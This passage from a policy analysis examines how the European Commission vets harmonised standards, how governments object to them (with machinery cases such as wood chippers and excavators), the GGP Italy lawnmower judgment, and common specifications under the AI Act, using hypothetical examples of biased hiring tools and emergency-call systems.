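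The password restriction also shows that the Commission can attach a condition to clauses without rejecting them. It could do the same with the emergency-call standard by denying the presumption to any supplier whose test recordings included no children or strong accents. This works only if someone notices the gap before citation, and it works better for missing safeguards than for lax thresholds. If a standard allowed too many errors, the Commission could withhold the presumption from the threshold but could not set a stricter one.

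Restrictions can be expensive for manufacturers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains that the law for a sector often requires an independent assessment when no harmonised standard covers a requirement. The AI Act could have the same effect on products that contain high-risk AI, because their makers need full coverage to assess themselves and a restricted standard might leave a gap. Firms would then have a strong interest in fighting restrictions, including some that protect the public.

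### Whether refusals concern form or safety

Standards writers often reply that many refusals concern how a text is drafted and make no difference to product safety. If so, the Commission's refusal rate is weak evidence of how many standards are technically inadequate.

Trade associations make related complaints. DigitalEurope (2024), which represents the digital technology industry, wants the assessment to focus on compliance with the Commission's request, "without subjective criteria that contradict the consensus-making process". Its *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) attributes delays in citation to the changes after *James Elliott* and to new requirements in the Commission's guidance. DigitalEurope thinks the regulation itself is sound and the problem is how the Commission applies it.

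CERRE also argues that turning a request into a standard is difficult, and that a single consultant is not obviously a better judge of the result than a committee of specialists. Nobody knows what the standard will contain when the Commission writes its request, so a consultant who later finds that the text does not satisfy the request may just be interpreting it differently. Consultants might also look for faults to justify their own role. CERRE acknowledges that nobody can test these suggestions without data on individual cases.

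The argument about expertise is persuasive on engineering questions, where the committee knows more. It is weaker on EN 18031, because a committee of specialists had agreed on clauses that would let a device go without a password, and people don't need expertise to see why that is a problem. The specialists may also have spent years discussing how a password should work without asking whether users could avoid having one.

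The published reasons do not show how common such cases are, because "inadequacy with EU law" could describe a missing line in an annex or a dangerous test. The European Commission did not break down the 371 refusals by reason, so its figures neither confirm nor refute the claim that most were about form.

In the EN 18031 decision, the Commission's restriction on the "rationale" and "guidance" sections concerns form, while its restrictions on passwords, parental control and updates concern security. This is only one decision, on an unusually contentious subject, but it shows that assessors do not deal only with formalities.

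Since 2017, groups representing consumers, workers and the environment have been able to submit formal opinions on CEN and CENELEC drafts. Of these opinions, 76% were favourable, while the consultants approved about 28% of the drafts they assessed. These groups would be expected to oppose an unsafe standard, so their higher approval rate gives some support to the claim that consultants often object on legal grounds that have little to do with safety. The comparison is rough because the groups have few technical staff, choose which drafts to comment on, and may see a draft at a different stage from the consultants.

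Many of the negative assessments probably concerned form, but form and substance are not fully separate, because some formal defects change what the presumption of conformity covers. If an annex states that a noise test supports a requirement on vibration, a drill manufacturer can claim the presumption for vibration without testing for vibration. An editor could correct the annex in five minutes, but if the error remained, an unsafe drill could reach the market.

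Consumer representatives want this check to continue. ANEC (2025) argues that the Commission already takes final responsibility for compliance in practice, with the consultants' support.

### How much time the assessment takes

*Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides from the Council of the European Union for national officials, breaks down how long a harmonised standard takes on average, using figures from the Commission's evaluation of the regulation. The earlier estimates cover the period before the 2012 regulation.

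| Stage | Before the regulation | In the 2025 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8–1 year | 1.7 years |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| Drafting | 2.9–5 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards bodies submit the finished standard | 5.4 years | 0.3 years |
| Commission cites it | Not available | 0.9 years |
| Total | 9.5–11.8 years | 6.1 years |

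Most of the large improvement that the six-year average seems to show comes from one stage. Standards bodies used to take more than five years to send finished standards to the Commission, and now take about three months. Excluding that stage and citation, for which no earlier figure exists, the process took between 4.1 and 6.4 years before the regulation and takes 4.9 years now.

The last 0.9 years, about 11 months, include the Commission's final assessment and the legal and administrative steps that follow it, so the final assessment takes at most 15% of the total time. The Commission takes almost twice as long to prepare a request. Assessment must also take up some of the 3.1 years of drafting, because consultants report during that stage and committees revise their drafts in response, but the evaluation gives no separate figure for this. It lists recurring quality problems in drafts,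 together with the controls that followed the court rulings, as one of five causes of delay. The others are procedural hurdles, pressure from new legislation, poor coordination and slow adoption of digital tools. The evaluation does not estimate how much of the six years is due to each.

CERRE's ETSI data suggest a modest effect on drafting. Some newer standards took longer to write, but the change was much smaller than the fall in the share of standards cited.

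The median time from delivery to citation rose from 238 days in 2018 to 292 in 2019, then fell to 228 in 2020 and 108 in 2021. The European Commission attributed the slower times in 2019 to a change in how it publishes citations. The evaluation's average of 11 months is much longer than the 2021 median, so either citation slowed down again or the evaluators counted differently. All these figures exclude standards that the Commission refuses to cite, so if it refuses the hardest cases, the average can fall while the problems remain.

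The evaluators asked 50 industry respondents whether they were satisfied with the time it takes to develop harmonised standards. A fifth said they were, and about half said they were not.

At the average pace, an AI standard that CEN and CENELEC adopt in December 2026 would reach the Commission in about March 2027 and the Official Journal in about February 2028, after the first high-risk requirements start to apply. The Commission can be much faster than average, as it was in 2021.

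### Standards that the Commission never received

Some standards, including some for medical devices, are missing from the Official Journal for reasons other than a refusal to cite them. Many European standards are based on documents from the international bodies ISO and IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Such standards make up 28% of CEN's harmonised standards and 67% of CENELEC's. In March 2024, after a court ruling on public access to standards, the Commission stopped receiving them, and ISO and IEC took the Commission to court.

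According to the European Commission, 117 standards were missing for this reason by May 2025. It reported serious disruption to the market entry of certain medical devices and to the opening of biobanks, and expected heat pumps to be affected next. Makers of these devices had to prove compliance by other, more expensive means. The dispute was about who controls and pays for the standards, so their absence is not evidence that assessors found medical-device standards unsafe.

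Standards bodies also rejected six of the 44 requests that the Commission issued between 2015 and 2020, over issues such as deadlines or whether a particular standard was needed. CEN accepted a request on marine equipment, but its committee did not move forward with the part on hoses. A count of missing citations used to measure quality control will therefore include some standards that nobody examined.

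### Defects that assessors missed

The Commission's refusal rate does not show how many standards it should have refused. Suppose the Commission receives 100 standards, of which 30 are technically inadequate. A careful assessor refuses all 30, along with seven technically sound standards that have minor legal flaws. A poor assessor refuses 30 sound standards and seven inadequate ones, so 23 inadequate standards gain the presumption of conformity. Both assessors refuse 37% of the standards, the same rate as the Commission's for 2018 to 2020.

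To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the standards that passed, which the evaluation was not designed to do. Its supporting evidence came from *Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (Bianchini, Gori and colleagues, 2025), which used desk research, a public consultation, surveys, interviews and a workshop. These methods can show that firms find the system slow or that small businesses struggle to take part. They are unlikely to reveal that a robustness test leaves out a tenth of a product's users, because the firms that rely on the test may not know about the problem, and those that do have little reason to mention it.

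The same difficulty affects captured standards. A consultant checking whether a text favours one firm will catch an obvious case, such as a requirement to use a patented component, but may miss a threshold that happens to suit the largest supplier, because it looks like any other threshold. If the Commission cites the standard, it will look the same in the statistics as a fair one.

Engineers could measure how many defects the assessments miss by taking a random sample of cited standards, buying products that conform to them and testing those products directly against the legal requirements.

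## Formal objections by governments

Without tests of this kind, the Commission depends on outsiders to report defects its own assessment missed. Article 11 of the 2012 regulation gives Member State governments and the European Parliament a formal right to do so. Governments seldom use it. In the cases of wood chippers and earth-moving machinery, people had died before the Commission acted.

### Who can object and what the Commission can decide

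A government or the Parliament can object if it considers that a harmonised standard "does not entirely satisfy" the legal requirements it aims to cover, so a single gap is enough. The objector must send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission must then consult the committee of government representatives for the relevant law, or sector experts if there is no such committee. The AI Act has no objection procedure for standards, so Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 would apply to them.

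If the Commission has not yet published a reference to the standard, it can publish one, refuse to publish one or publish one with a restriction. If it has already published a reference, it can maintain, restrict or withdraw it. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard.

Before a standard is cited, the Commission must take into account the opinion of the committee of governments that oversees the 2012 regulation, but can depart from it. After citation, a qualified majority of those governments (at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population) can block the Commission's decision. This makes it slightly harder to remove a presumption of conformity than to withhold one.

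Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on an objection, and an objection does not suspend the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers can therefore keep relying on a cited standard while the objection is pending.

A government could not easily use a formal objection against a captured standard, such as the one that requires five million past job applications, because the government would have to name a requirement of the AI Act that the standard does not meet.

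### Wood chippers

A wood chipper pulls branches towards its blades, and it can pull the operator in too if a branch catches a sleeve. EN 13525, the European safety standard for these machines, contained a clause on stopping the infeed. In July 2012 France objected that the standard did not properly account for operators who were already caught and could not reach the emergency stop.

The European Commission examined the standard with government representatives and agreed with France. According to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 17 December 2014*, machines built to the standard posed major risks to operators and bystanders, and fatal accidents had already occurred. The Commission withdrew the reference.

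The drafters had provided a way to stop the machine but had not thought enough about where the operator would be when it had to be stopped. People drafting a standard on human oversight of AI could repeat this mistake by requiring a stop button without considering whether someone could notice the problem and press it in time.

The Commission had cited an earlier version of EN 13525 on 6 November 2007. France objected 56 months later, and the Commission decided 29 months after that. If the earlier version had the same defect, then for about seven years manufacturers could claim the presumption of conformity for an unsafe design.

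After the withdrawal, manufacturers had to prove the safety of their chippers without a cited standard for at least five years, unless the European Commission cited another version before the revised EN 13525:2020. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/436* (2019), as later amended, cites that revised version.

### Front loaders

On 6 June 2022, Germany objected to EN 12525, the safety standard for front loaders, which are pairs of lifting arms on the front of tractors. Farmers use them to raise loads such as hay bales, which can roll back and fall onto the cab. According to *Formal objection raised against safety standard EN 12525 "front loaders"*, a notice from CEMA, the European farm machinery association, Germany complained that the standard had no design requirement to prevent this accident or reduce the harm, and relied on organisational statements about the tractor.

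According to the European Commission, Germany argued that the standard chose organisational measures over technical ones. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to design out hazards if they can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users. A standard that skips the first two steps and relies on instructions leaves the farmer to prevent an accident that the manufacturer might have prevented.

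The AI Act puts risk management measures in nearly the same order. Providers must first reduce risks through design, then add controls, and then inform and train the organisations that use the system. An AI committee may be tempted to start with the last step, because instructions cost less than redesigning a system and competing firms can agree on them more easily.

Germany contested the 2010 version of EN 12525, so up to 149 months may have passed between the standard's citation and the objection. The Commission decided the case in 2024, about two years after Germany objected.

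### Earth-moving machinery

Drivers of excavators and similar machines can fail to see people standing close by. EN 474-1, the general safety standard for earth-moving machinery, relied on ISO 5006, an international test of the driver's field of view. *Formal objection against EN 474-1 referring ISO 5006* (2016), a paper by the construction equipment industry association CECE, explains that the test requires the driver to be able to see an object 1.5 metres tall placed one metre from the machine. A machine could meet this requirement even if its driver could not see a worker crouching at that distance.

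One person sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents in Germany, arguing that drivers had not been able to see enough. The European Commission then examined the relevant machinery standard with government representatives and concluded that machines built to it did not give drivers enough visibility to work without risk to themselves or others. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) removed the presumption of conformity from the visibility clause and kept the rest of the standard in force.

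No government started this case, and CECE points out that no market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products on sale) had challenged either the standard or the machines. CECE also argues that the restriction did not mean the machines were dangerous, because many manufacturers already did more than the standard required. That is a fair point about individual machines, but the lack of challenges is weak evidence that the standard was adequate. When the authorities did look at the issue, their cooperation group recommended lowering the test object to one metre where necessary.

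The Commission cited this version of EN 474-1 on 28 November 2013 and restricted it 13 months later. The decision does not date the petitions, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before the complaint. The defect probably predates the citation, because this version replaced an earlier one and the ISO test dates from 2006.

CEN's 2018 version of the standard still left poor visibility on hydraulic excavators, so the Commission cited it with a new restriction. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021), the Commission concluded that the 2019 version had solved the visibility problem. But government representatives had meanwhile raised a different hazard. Excavator operators use quick couplers to swap a bucket for another tool, and the standard did not require an active warning if the tool was not locked on properly. Member States had recorded many serious injuries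 and deaths, and the Commission restricted the standard again.

The restriction was itself faulty, and the European Union later issued a correction acknowledging that the 2021 text confused the two defects and that visibility on hydraulic excavators was still inadequate. The Commission had approved an ineffective repair more than six years after the first restriction.

Restrictions also apply only to new products. CECE advised owners that machines sold before the restriction took effect on 28 January 2015 were still presumed to comply and did not need modification unless a site-specific risk assessment showed otherwise. AI providers could correct systems already in use with a software update, but a restriction on a standard would not by itself require this.

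### How many objections there have been

The European Commission's *Notification system*, a web page that alerts stakeholders to pending decisions on standards, lists 43 objections from June 2013 to December 2025. The dates below are those of the notices, which the Commission has published a few weeks to four months after receiving an objection.

| Products | Standards and notification dates | Objections |
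|---|---|---|
| Construction products | Heating-oil tanks, wood flooring, concrete slabs, mineral wool, manhole covers, steel tanks, sports floors, armourstone, room heaters and concrete aggregates (December 2015); concrete aggregates again (April 2025) | 11 |
| Household appliances | Grills and toasters, appliances for heating liquids (September 2014); kitchen machines, whirlpool baths (January 2015); refrigerators (October 2016); general requirements (June and September 2023); ultraviolet and infrared skin appliances (July 2023) | 8 |
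| Machinery and vehicles | Boring and routing machines (January 2018); electric bicycles (January 2020); hand-held power tools (June 2022); front loaders (July 2022); quad bikes (October 2022); garden shredders (September 2023); ride-on lawnmowers (December 2025) | 7 |
| Protective equipment | Inflatable protectors for motorcyclists (June 2013); lifejackets (November 2014 and November 2020); filtering masks (November 2023) | 4 |
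| Toys | Mechanical properties (March 2017 and February 2024); flammability (February 2020) | 3 |
| Medical devices | Condoms (December 2014 and February 2016); sterilisation residues and leachable substances (July 2015) | 3 |
| Gas appliances | Appliances with horizontal cartridges (February and March 2023); large outdoor burners (April 2023) | 3 |
| Mobile phones and wireless devices | Exposure to electromagnetic fields (November 2014 and October 2020) | 2 |
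| Water meters and pressure equipment | Water meters (July 2016); safety valves (November 2017) | 2 |

The list omits the petitions about earth-moving machinery, France's 2012 objection to wood chippers, and another French objection to a machinery standard that the European Commission dated to May 2013.

Formal objections are rare compared with the number of standards. Between 2018 and 2020 the Commission cited 576 new standards and turned down 371, but notified only five objections. Governments could also object to older standards, so the five objections may not all concern the 576, but the Commission's own assessment clearly stopped far more texts than objections did.

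Restrictions are also rare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/80* (2026) names 12 rows with restrictions in the list of cited machinery standards. The row numbers go up to at least 681, so fewer than 2% of the rows have a restriction, and some of those restrictions did not come from a government objection.

The list does not include outcomes, so it does not show how often governments win. Published decisions probably overstate their success, because an unsuccessful objection does not change the Official Journal. The Commission was still citing the electric bicycle standard without restriction in September 2022, more than two and a half years after it notified the objection. It may have rejected the objection or not yet decided. Germany went to court because it was dissatisfied with the handling of its objections to construction standards.

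The Commission restricted the standard for boring and routing machines because following one of its clauses did not ensure that guards were hard to bypass. For the toy flammability standard, the Commission published a draft decision together with Germany's objection.

Six standards or groups of standards, including those for lifejackets and condoms, appear twice in the list. Some of the repeated objections concern a later version of the standard, which suggests that revision does not always end the dispute.

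### Why decisions take years

Germany waited longest over EN 60335-2-14, a standard for kitchen machines. Testers used a probe in place of part of the human body to check whether a user could touch the blades of a running blender. Germany argued that the probe was not based on human measurements, so a blender could pass even if a real hand could reach the blades. The emergency-call standard has the same kind of defect because the recordings it uses in place of callers do not resemble all of them.

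Germany objected on 15 December 2014. On 17 July 2025, 127 months later, the Commission decided not to cite the standard. That interval overstates the harm from the delay because, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1464* (2025), the presumption of conformity had already lapsed in 2016, when a new directive replaced the old one and the Commission left the standard off its first list under the new law. Germany updated its objection in 2021, and the responsible committee discussed it in June 2024.

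In its 2025 evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission reported that the system of formal objections is considered "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". The Commission attributes the wider loss of efficiency to administrative steps it added over the past ten years in response to court rulings, and it considers these steps necessary.

Individual cases suggest that this is only part of the explanation. France's objection to a wood chipper standard took 29 months and ended in 2014, two years before the *James Elliott* ruling. Germany's objection to EN 50434, a standard for garden shredders, took 31 months and ended in 2026. If the new steps were the main cause of delay, the shredder case should have taken much longer than the chipper case.

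The dates in the shredder case show where the time went.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Germany's objection (May 2023) to the first meeting of the expert group | 5.5 months |
| From the first to the fourth expert meeting (April 2025) | 17 months |
| From the fourth meeting to consultation of the committee (October 2025) | 6 months |
| From that consultation to the decision (January 2026) | 3 months |

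The expert group discussed the case about every six months, so each question it left open could add half a year. The committee consultation and adoption, the stages most likely to reflect the new legal steps, took three months. Even if legal preparation took up all the time after the last expert meeting, it would account for nine of the 31 months. More frequent meetings might have saved more time than simpler legal procedures.

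Some of the discussion probably improved the decision. Germany argued that the standard did not address the risk of the machine throwing branches back out. The Commission agreed that ejected objects were a problem but found that a different legal requirement applied. It restricted the standard only for machines whose shredding parts can rotate at more than 300 revolutions per minute. Withdrawing the whole standard would also have affected makers of slower machines.

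An AI standard would raise harder questions than a standard for garden shredders. If a government objected to an AI standard on 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements start to apply, and the case took 31 months, the Commission would decide in July 2030. By then, providers would probably have replaced many of their systems, possibly checking each replacement with the same defective test. Orgalim, the technology manufacturers' association, has asked for smoother processes for formal objections in the revised regulation. Governments can already object to an AI standard before the Commission cites it, when no provider has the presumption of conformity yet.

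### Whether few objections mean good standards

The small number of objections may have innocent explanations. The Commission rejects many weak texts before citation, and committees often fix defects in the next revision without a formal dispute. Governments can also raise problems informally through their national standards bodies. For mature products such as steel ropes or hedge trimmers, drafters have been able to learn from decades of accidents.

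But the number of objections also changes so quickly that the quality of standards is unlikely to explain it. The Commission notified none in 2019 or 2021 and eight in 2023. On one day in December 2015 it notified ten, all about construction products. The changes more likely reflect how much effort governments put into objecting.

Few governments seem to file formal objections. France objected to the wood chipper standard, and Germany objected to those for front loaders, kitchen machines, garden shredders and toy flammability. The list of 43 does not name the objectors, so other countries may have objected to other standards. But if specialists in two countries find most of the defects, a standard with a defect they miss could remain in force across the EU.

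The history of EN 474-1 is the best evidence that the objection process is weak at detecting faults. National authorities had not challenged the standard's visibility test before one person petitioned the Parliament, and the Commission then found that the standard did not meet the legal requirements. The quick-coupler defect came up only while officials were re-examining the standard. EN 474-1 is one of several hundred standards and covers a particularly hazardous product, but its history shows that a standard can have serious faults and still go years without an objection.

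Deaths and injuries provided much of the evidence in these cases. It is terrible to have to wait for such evidence, but deaths and injuries are hard to overlook, and an investigator can usually tell which machine was involved. Governments can also find defects by examining the test itself, as Germany did when it criticized the blender probe.

### What could reveal a defect in an AI standard

Some AI failures, such as a medical device giving a patient the wrong dose, will be as visible as a machinery accident, but many others will show up only in statistics.

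Suppose an emergency centre takes 1,000 calls a day and uses the system that passed the test with recordings of adult native speakers. The system wrongly ranks about 28 of the 920 calls from adult native speakers and 32 of the 80 calls from children and people with strong accents, so those 80 callers account for more than half of the mistakes. But the centre sees only about 60 mistakes a day, about 10 more than the standard's pass mark would have allowed, and it is hard to tell an ambulance delayed by one of them from any other late ambulance.

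To find the defect, the centre would have to compare each ranking with the urgency the ambulance crew found on arrival, and then compare error rates for different groups of callers, an analysis that chipper accidents did not need.

The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. These reports are the closest equivalent to accident records, but a provider can report an incident only if it suspects that its system contributed to the harm. In the ambulance example, it might never learn that a wrong ranking caused a particular delay.

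Discrimination is even harder to recognise, because the standard itself can influence whether anyone sees the harm. The tool that shortlisted 60% of well-qualified men and 40% of well-qualified women passed a test based on all applicants, so its provider could conclude that it had nothing to report. A rejected applicant would know only that she did not get an interview, whereas an injured chipper operator would know that something went wrong without reading EN 13525.

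Authorities could look for harm using measures that the standard does not use. Equality bodies could compare outcomes for well-qualified men and women across many employers, and emergency services could publish error rates by language and age. Both would need records linking the system's decisions to what happened afterwards, which employers and hospitals may not keep unless asked. Collecting data on accents or ethnicity also carries privacy risks, so the analysis would need safeguards.

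AI has an advantage over machinery in testing. A government laboratory could run an emergency-call system on thousands of new recordings, including some of children and people with strong accents, without putting a caller at risk. It could do this while the standard was still a draft and use the results as the detailed explanation that Article 11 requires. The main obstacles would be getting access to the systems, suitable recordings and enough staff time.

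Outsiders can help only if they can read the standard. The Commission's proposed standardisation regulation would provide free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A researcher who noticed that the test recordings included no children could then alert a government, or petition the European Parliament as the person in the earth-moving machinery case did.

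## Safeguard procedures and common specifications

To file a formal objection, a government must identify a fault in the standard. The safeguard procedure starts instead when a national authority finds a product unlawful. If the Commission traces the problem to a standard, it must open the objection procedure. Neither procedure gives firms a replacement for a faulty standard, so the AI Act also lets the Commission write common specifications.

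### From a product to its standard

Article 79 of the AI Act governs the national stage. If a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements, whatever standards the provider followed. If the system fails, the authority tells the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not do enough, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other Member States. The notification must give the cause of the failure, and one of the four listed causes is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards or common specifications".

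Authorities in other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and the other countries must act against the system too. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult both sides and decide within six months of the notification. If the Commission rejects the ban, the authority that imposed it must lift it.

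Suppose a provider launches the hiring tool from the bias example in January 2028. The tool meets a cited standard whose bias test covers all applicants, qualified or not. An equality body compares results across several employers and alerts the market surveillance authority. The provider holds the presumption of conformity, so the authority must prove that the tool breaks the Act's rules on bias. It runs a trial that compares only well-qualified applicants and finds a large gap between men and women. In early March it orders the provider to fix the gap.

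The provider may adjust the tool, which solves the problem for its customers, but the authority has to name the cause only when it notifies a ban. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority must report its findings to the Commission. The Commission might then learn about the flaw in the standard, but Article 81 would not oblige it to act, and other tools with the same gap would stay on sale.

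If the provider refuses, saying it did what the standard required, the authority bans the tool in late March and notifies the Commission in early April, naming the standard as the cause. The provider's home country has until early July to object, perhaps arguing that a firm should not suffer for following an EU-approved standard. The Commission then has until early October to decide.

The Commission is in an awkward position because it has already approved the standard. It could uphold the ban and blame the provider, for instance for poor risk management, and leave the standard alone. If it blames the standard instead, it admits that it cited a faulty text and must start the objection procedure, which has no deadline. At the pace of the garden shredder case, that procedure would end in May 2031. Until then, providers of similar tools would keep the presumption of conformity, and authorities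 would have to build a case against each one.

An uncontested ban might not affect the standard. The Commission's duty to open the objection procedure is in Article 81, which deals with contested measures. If every country agrees that the tool is unlawful, the Commission has nothing to decide, and the text does not make clear whether the duty still applies. Any government could still lodge its own formal objection. The procedure is also of little use against a captured standard that produces safe products. The tools that met the requirement for five million past applications worked well, so no authority would have reason to investigate them.

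### Systems outside the national route

The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act limited which systems national authorities can pursue in this way. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the provider had launched its hiring tool in November 2027, the authority could not have enforced the bias rules against it.

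The European Union also took authority over many AI systems away from national authorities and gave it solely to the Commission's AI Office. These are systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in products covered by EU product law and AI for critical infrastructure, but not hiring tools. If a national authority suspects that a hiring tool under the AI Office's authority breaks the law, it can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

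This could make enforcement more consistent, and the AI Office may well have more expertise than a small national authority. But the Commission would be investigating products built to standards it had itself approved. National authorities could disagree with the Commission in the Latvian and German cases, but for tools built on a provider's own model, they could only request an investigation.

### The Latvian lawnmower

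In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ended a dispute over a lawnmower. The case shows what a manufacturer can argue when an authority ignores the presumption of conformity.

In April 2013 Latvia's consumer protection authority obtained several electric mowers made by Global Garden Products (GGP), an Italian company. A Slovenian institute inspected one and measured 87 mm between the edge of the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version of the European standard required at least 120 mm. But GGP had built the mower to the 2006 version, which set no precise minimum.

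Latvia announced that it would prohibit sales, and GGP and its distributor withdrew the mower. In July 2014, Latvia notified the Commission that the mower did not meet the directive's safety requirements. The Commission agreed in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/902* (2015), and Swedish authorities then announced that nobody could sell or use the mower. GGP went to court because of the damage to its reputation, even though it had already stopped making the mower.

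GGP argued that the 2006 version still gave it the presumption of conformity when it made the mower. CENELEC had set 1 September 2013 as the date for withdrawing that version, and according to a note in the Official Journal, the presumption generally ended on the withdrawal date. The Commission replied that it had cited the 2006 version under an older machinery directive, so the presumption had ended when that directive did, in December 2009.

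The General Court sided with GGP, holding that a citation remains valid until the Commission publicly ends it, because firms must be able to foresee which rules apply to them. The Court estimated that the Commission's reading would have left manufacturers with about 200 fewer standards to rely on when the new directive took effect. It annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had relied only on the mower's failure to meet the newer version of the standard.

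GGP also complained that Latvia had not properly notified it of the ban or of its right to appeal. The Court rejected this argument because national courts, not the Commission, must review whether an authority followed the correct procedure. An AI provider with a similar complaint might therefore need to bring two cases, one at EU level and one in the courts of either its own country or the country that imposed the ban.

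The Court added that the presumption can be rebutted. Latvia could have acted against a mower that met a valid standard if it had proved that the mower breached the directive's safety requirements. But it had only compared the mower's 87 mm distance with the figure in a standard, without showing that this distance let the blade reach someone's foot.

After the judgment, the Commission asked Latvia for more information, and Latvia confirmed that it had assessed the mower only against the 2010 version. The Commission found the ban unjustified in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018), 53 months after Latvia's notification and more than five years after GGP had stopped making the mower.

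Latvia may still have been right about the danger. The drafters of the 2010 version presumably had a reason for adding a minimum distance, and if 87 mm was unsafe, the 2006 version was technically inadequate. But neither Latvia nor the Commission tried to prove this. The Court pointed out that the Commission could have declared that the old version no longer gave a presumption of conformity, or used the formal procedure for disputing a standard.

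AI authorities could easily repeat Latvia's mistake, because committees will probably revise AI standards often. Suppose CEN and CENELEC add a comparison of well-qualified applicants to the bias test in 2029, and the old version stays valid until 2031. An authority could not ban a hiring tool in 2030 merely because it failed the new test. It could use the new test to gather evidence, but would have to explain why the result showed a breach of the Act. Providers also need to know which version counts, a point the German electrical industry association ZVEI made to manufacturers in its note on the judgment, *Bedeutung des EuG-Urteils „Global Garden“* (2017).

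The judgment also exposes a weakness in the AI Act's procedure. The Court held that the machinery directive's safeguard clause also covered voluntary withdrawals, because otherwise the Commission and other countries would not hear about many dangerous machines. Under the AI Act, a provider that withdraws its system in time avoids both a ban and the notification that would identify a faulty standard.

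### Common specifications under the AI Act

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications for the technical requirements on high-risk systems and for some obligations on general-purpose models. It must first have asked the standards bodies for a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
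- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already list a standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to list one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines for AI standards, so the Commission already has one of the four grounds for adopting common specifications where those standards are late. The Commission largely decides for itself whether it expects to list them within a reasonable period.

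Because of the condition about the Official Journal, the Commission cannot replace a faulty cited standard with common specifications until it has withdrawn that standard. In the hiring example, withdrawing the bias standard could take years. Common specifications are therefore mainly a remedy for standards that are late or that the Commission has refused to cite. They also cannot replace EN 18286, the quality management standard, because for high-risk systems Article 41 covers only the technical requirements.

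Before drafting a common specification, the Commission must tell the committee of governments that oversees the 2012 regulation that it considers the conditions met. It must then consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and researchers. A committee of national governments votes on the final text and can block it by a qualified majority. Governments have no such vote on an ordinary citation, so a value judgement such as the acceptable level of bias would receive more political scrutiny in a common specification.

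A system that follows a common specification has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. Providers that choose another method must justify that it meets the requirements to an equivalent level. Article 40 contains no such duty for providers that do not follow a harmonised standard, so common specifications are harder to avoid, even though they are formally optional.

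If a government thinks that a common specification falls short of the Act, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission must assess the explanation, but only has to amend the specification "if appropriate". The European Parliament has no corresponding right, although it can object to a harmonised standard.

Once the Commission cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification or the part that overlaps. For example, a common specification might require hiring tools to shortlist well-qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for well-qualified men, and CEN and CENELEC might later finish a standard that requires only 85%. If 85% also satisfies the Act, the Commission has to cite the standard and drop its own figure, so a threshold chosen by a private committee would replace one that governments had voted on.

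### Whether the Commission should use them

Common specifications could make it easier for the Commission to refuse a weak standard. Suppose CEN and CENELEC deliver a bias standard with a lax threshold in the summer of 2027. If the Commission refuses to cite it and has no alternative, providers of hiring tools will have to prove compliance without a cited standard in December. Firms and governments would probably urge the Commission to accept the text, and the committee drafting it would know this. If the Commission could publish its own threshold instead, the committee would have more reason to propose an acceptable one.

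The European Commission has done little to make this threat credible. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said that it was not planning common specifications for AI. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards deficient. But following guidance does not give a presumption of conformity. And if the Commission waited for finished standards and refused one in autumn 2027, it would have only weeks to draft an alternative, consult on it and win a vote by the December date.

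The July 2026 amendments left Article 41 unchanged. In the preamble, the European Union lists common specifications among the tools that help firms comply, and calls on the Commission to have support measures in place in time, without specifying which measures. The amendments also let machines with high-risk AI rely on any standards or common specifications adopted under the AI Act until machinery law has its own for AI.

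The main argument against common specifications is that the Commission has less ready access to expertise. A JTC 21 working group can draw on people who build and test AI systems, while the Commission would have to find or hire its own specialists. The Commission would also probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC to reuse a committee's draft and correct only the faulty clause, because, as it told the Ombudsman, experts assign the rights in their contributions to those bodies. Without permission, it might have to rewrite an entire standard to change one number.

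*Common Specifications*, a 2025 policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises further objections. The EU has not made clear who would draft common specifications or how open the process would be. World Trade Organization rules also call for technical regulations to build on international standards. If the Commission wrote its own rules, exporters might have to meet one set in Europe and another elsewhere. If it borrowed from ISO or IEC texts, it could face a copyright dispute.

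The concern about drafting is serious because lobbyists could try to influence a few officials as easily as a committee, perhaps with fewer rivals present to object. The Act's advisory forum offers some protection, but the Commission only has to consult it, not follow its advice. Divergence from international standards matters less where the EU has decided that it needs something different. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, so exporters would face a separate European text whoever wrote it. The Swedish argument is stronger for methods of measuring accuracy or recording events, where engineers everywhere need much the same thing.

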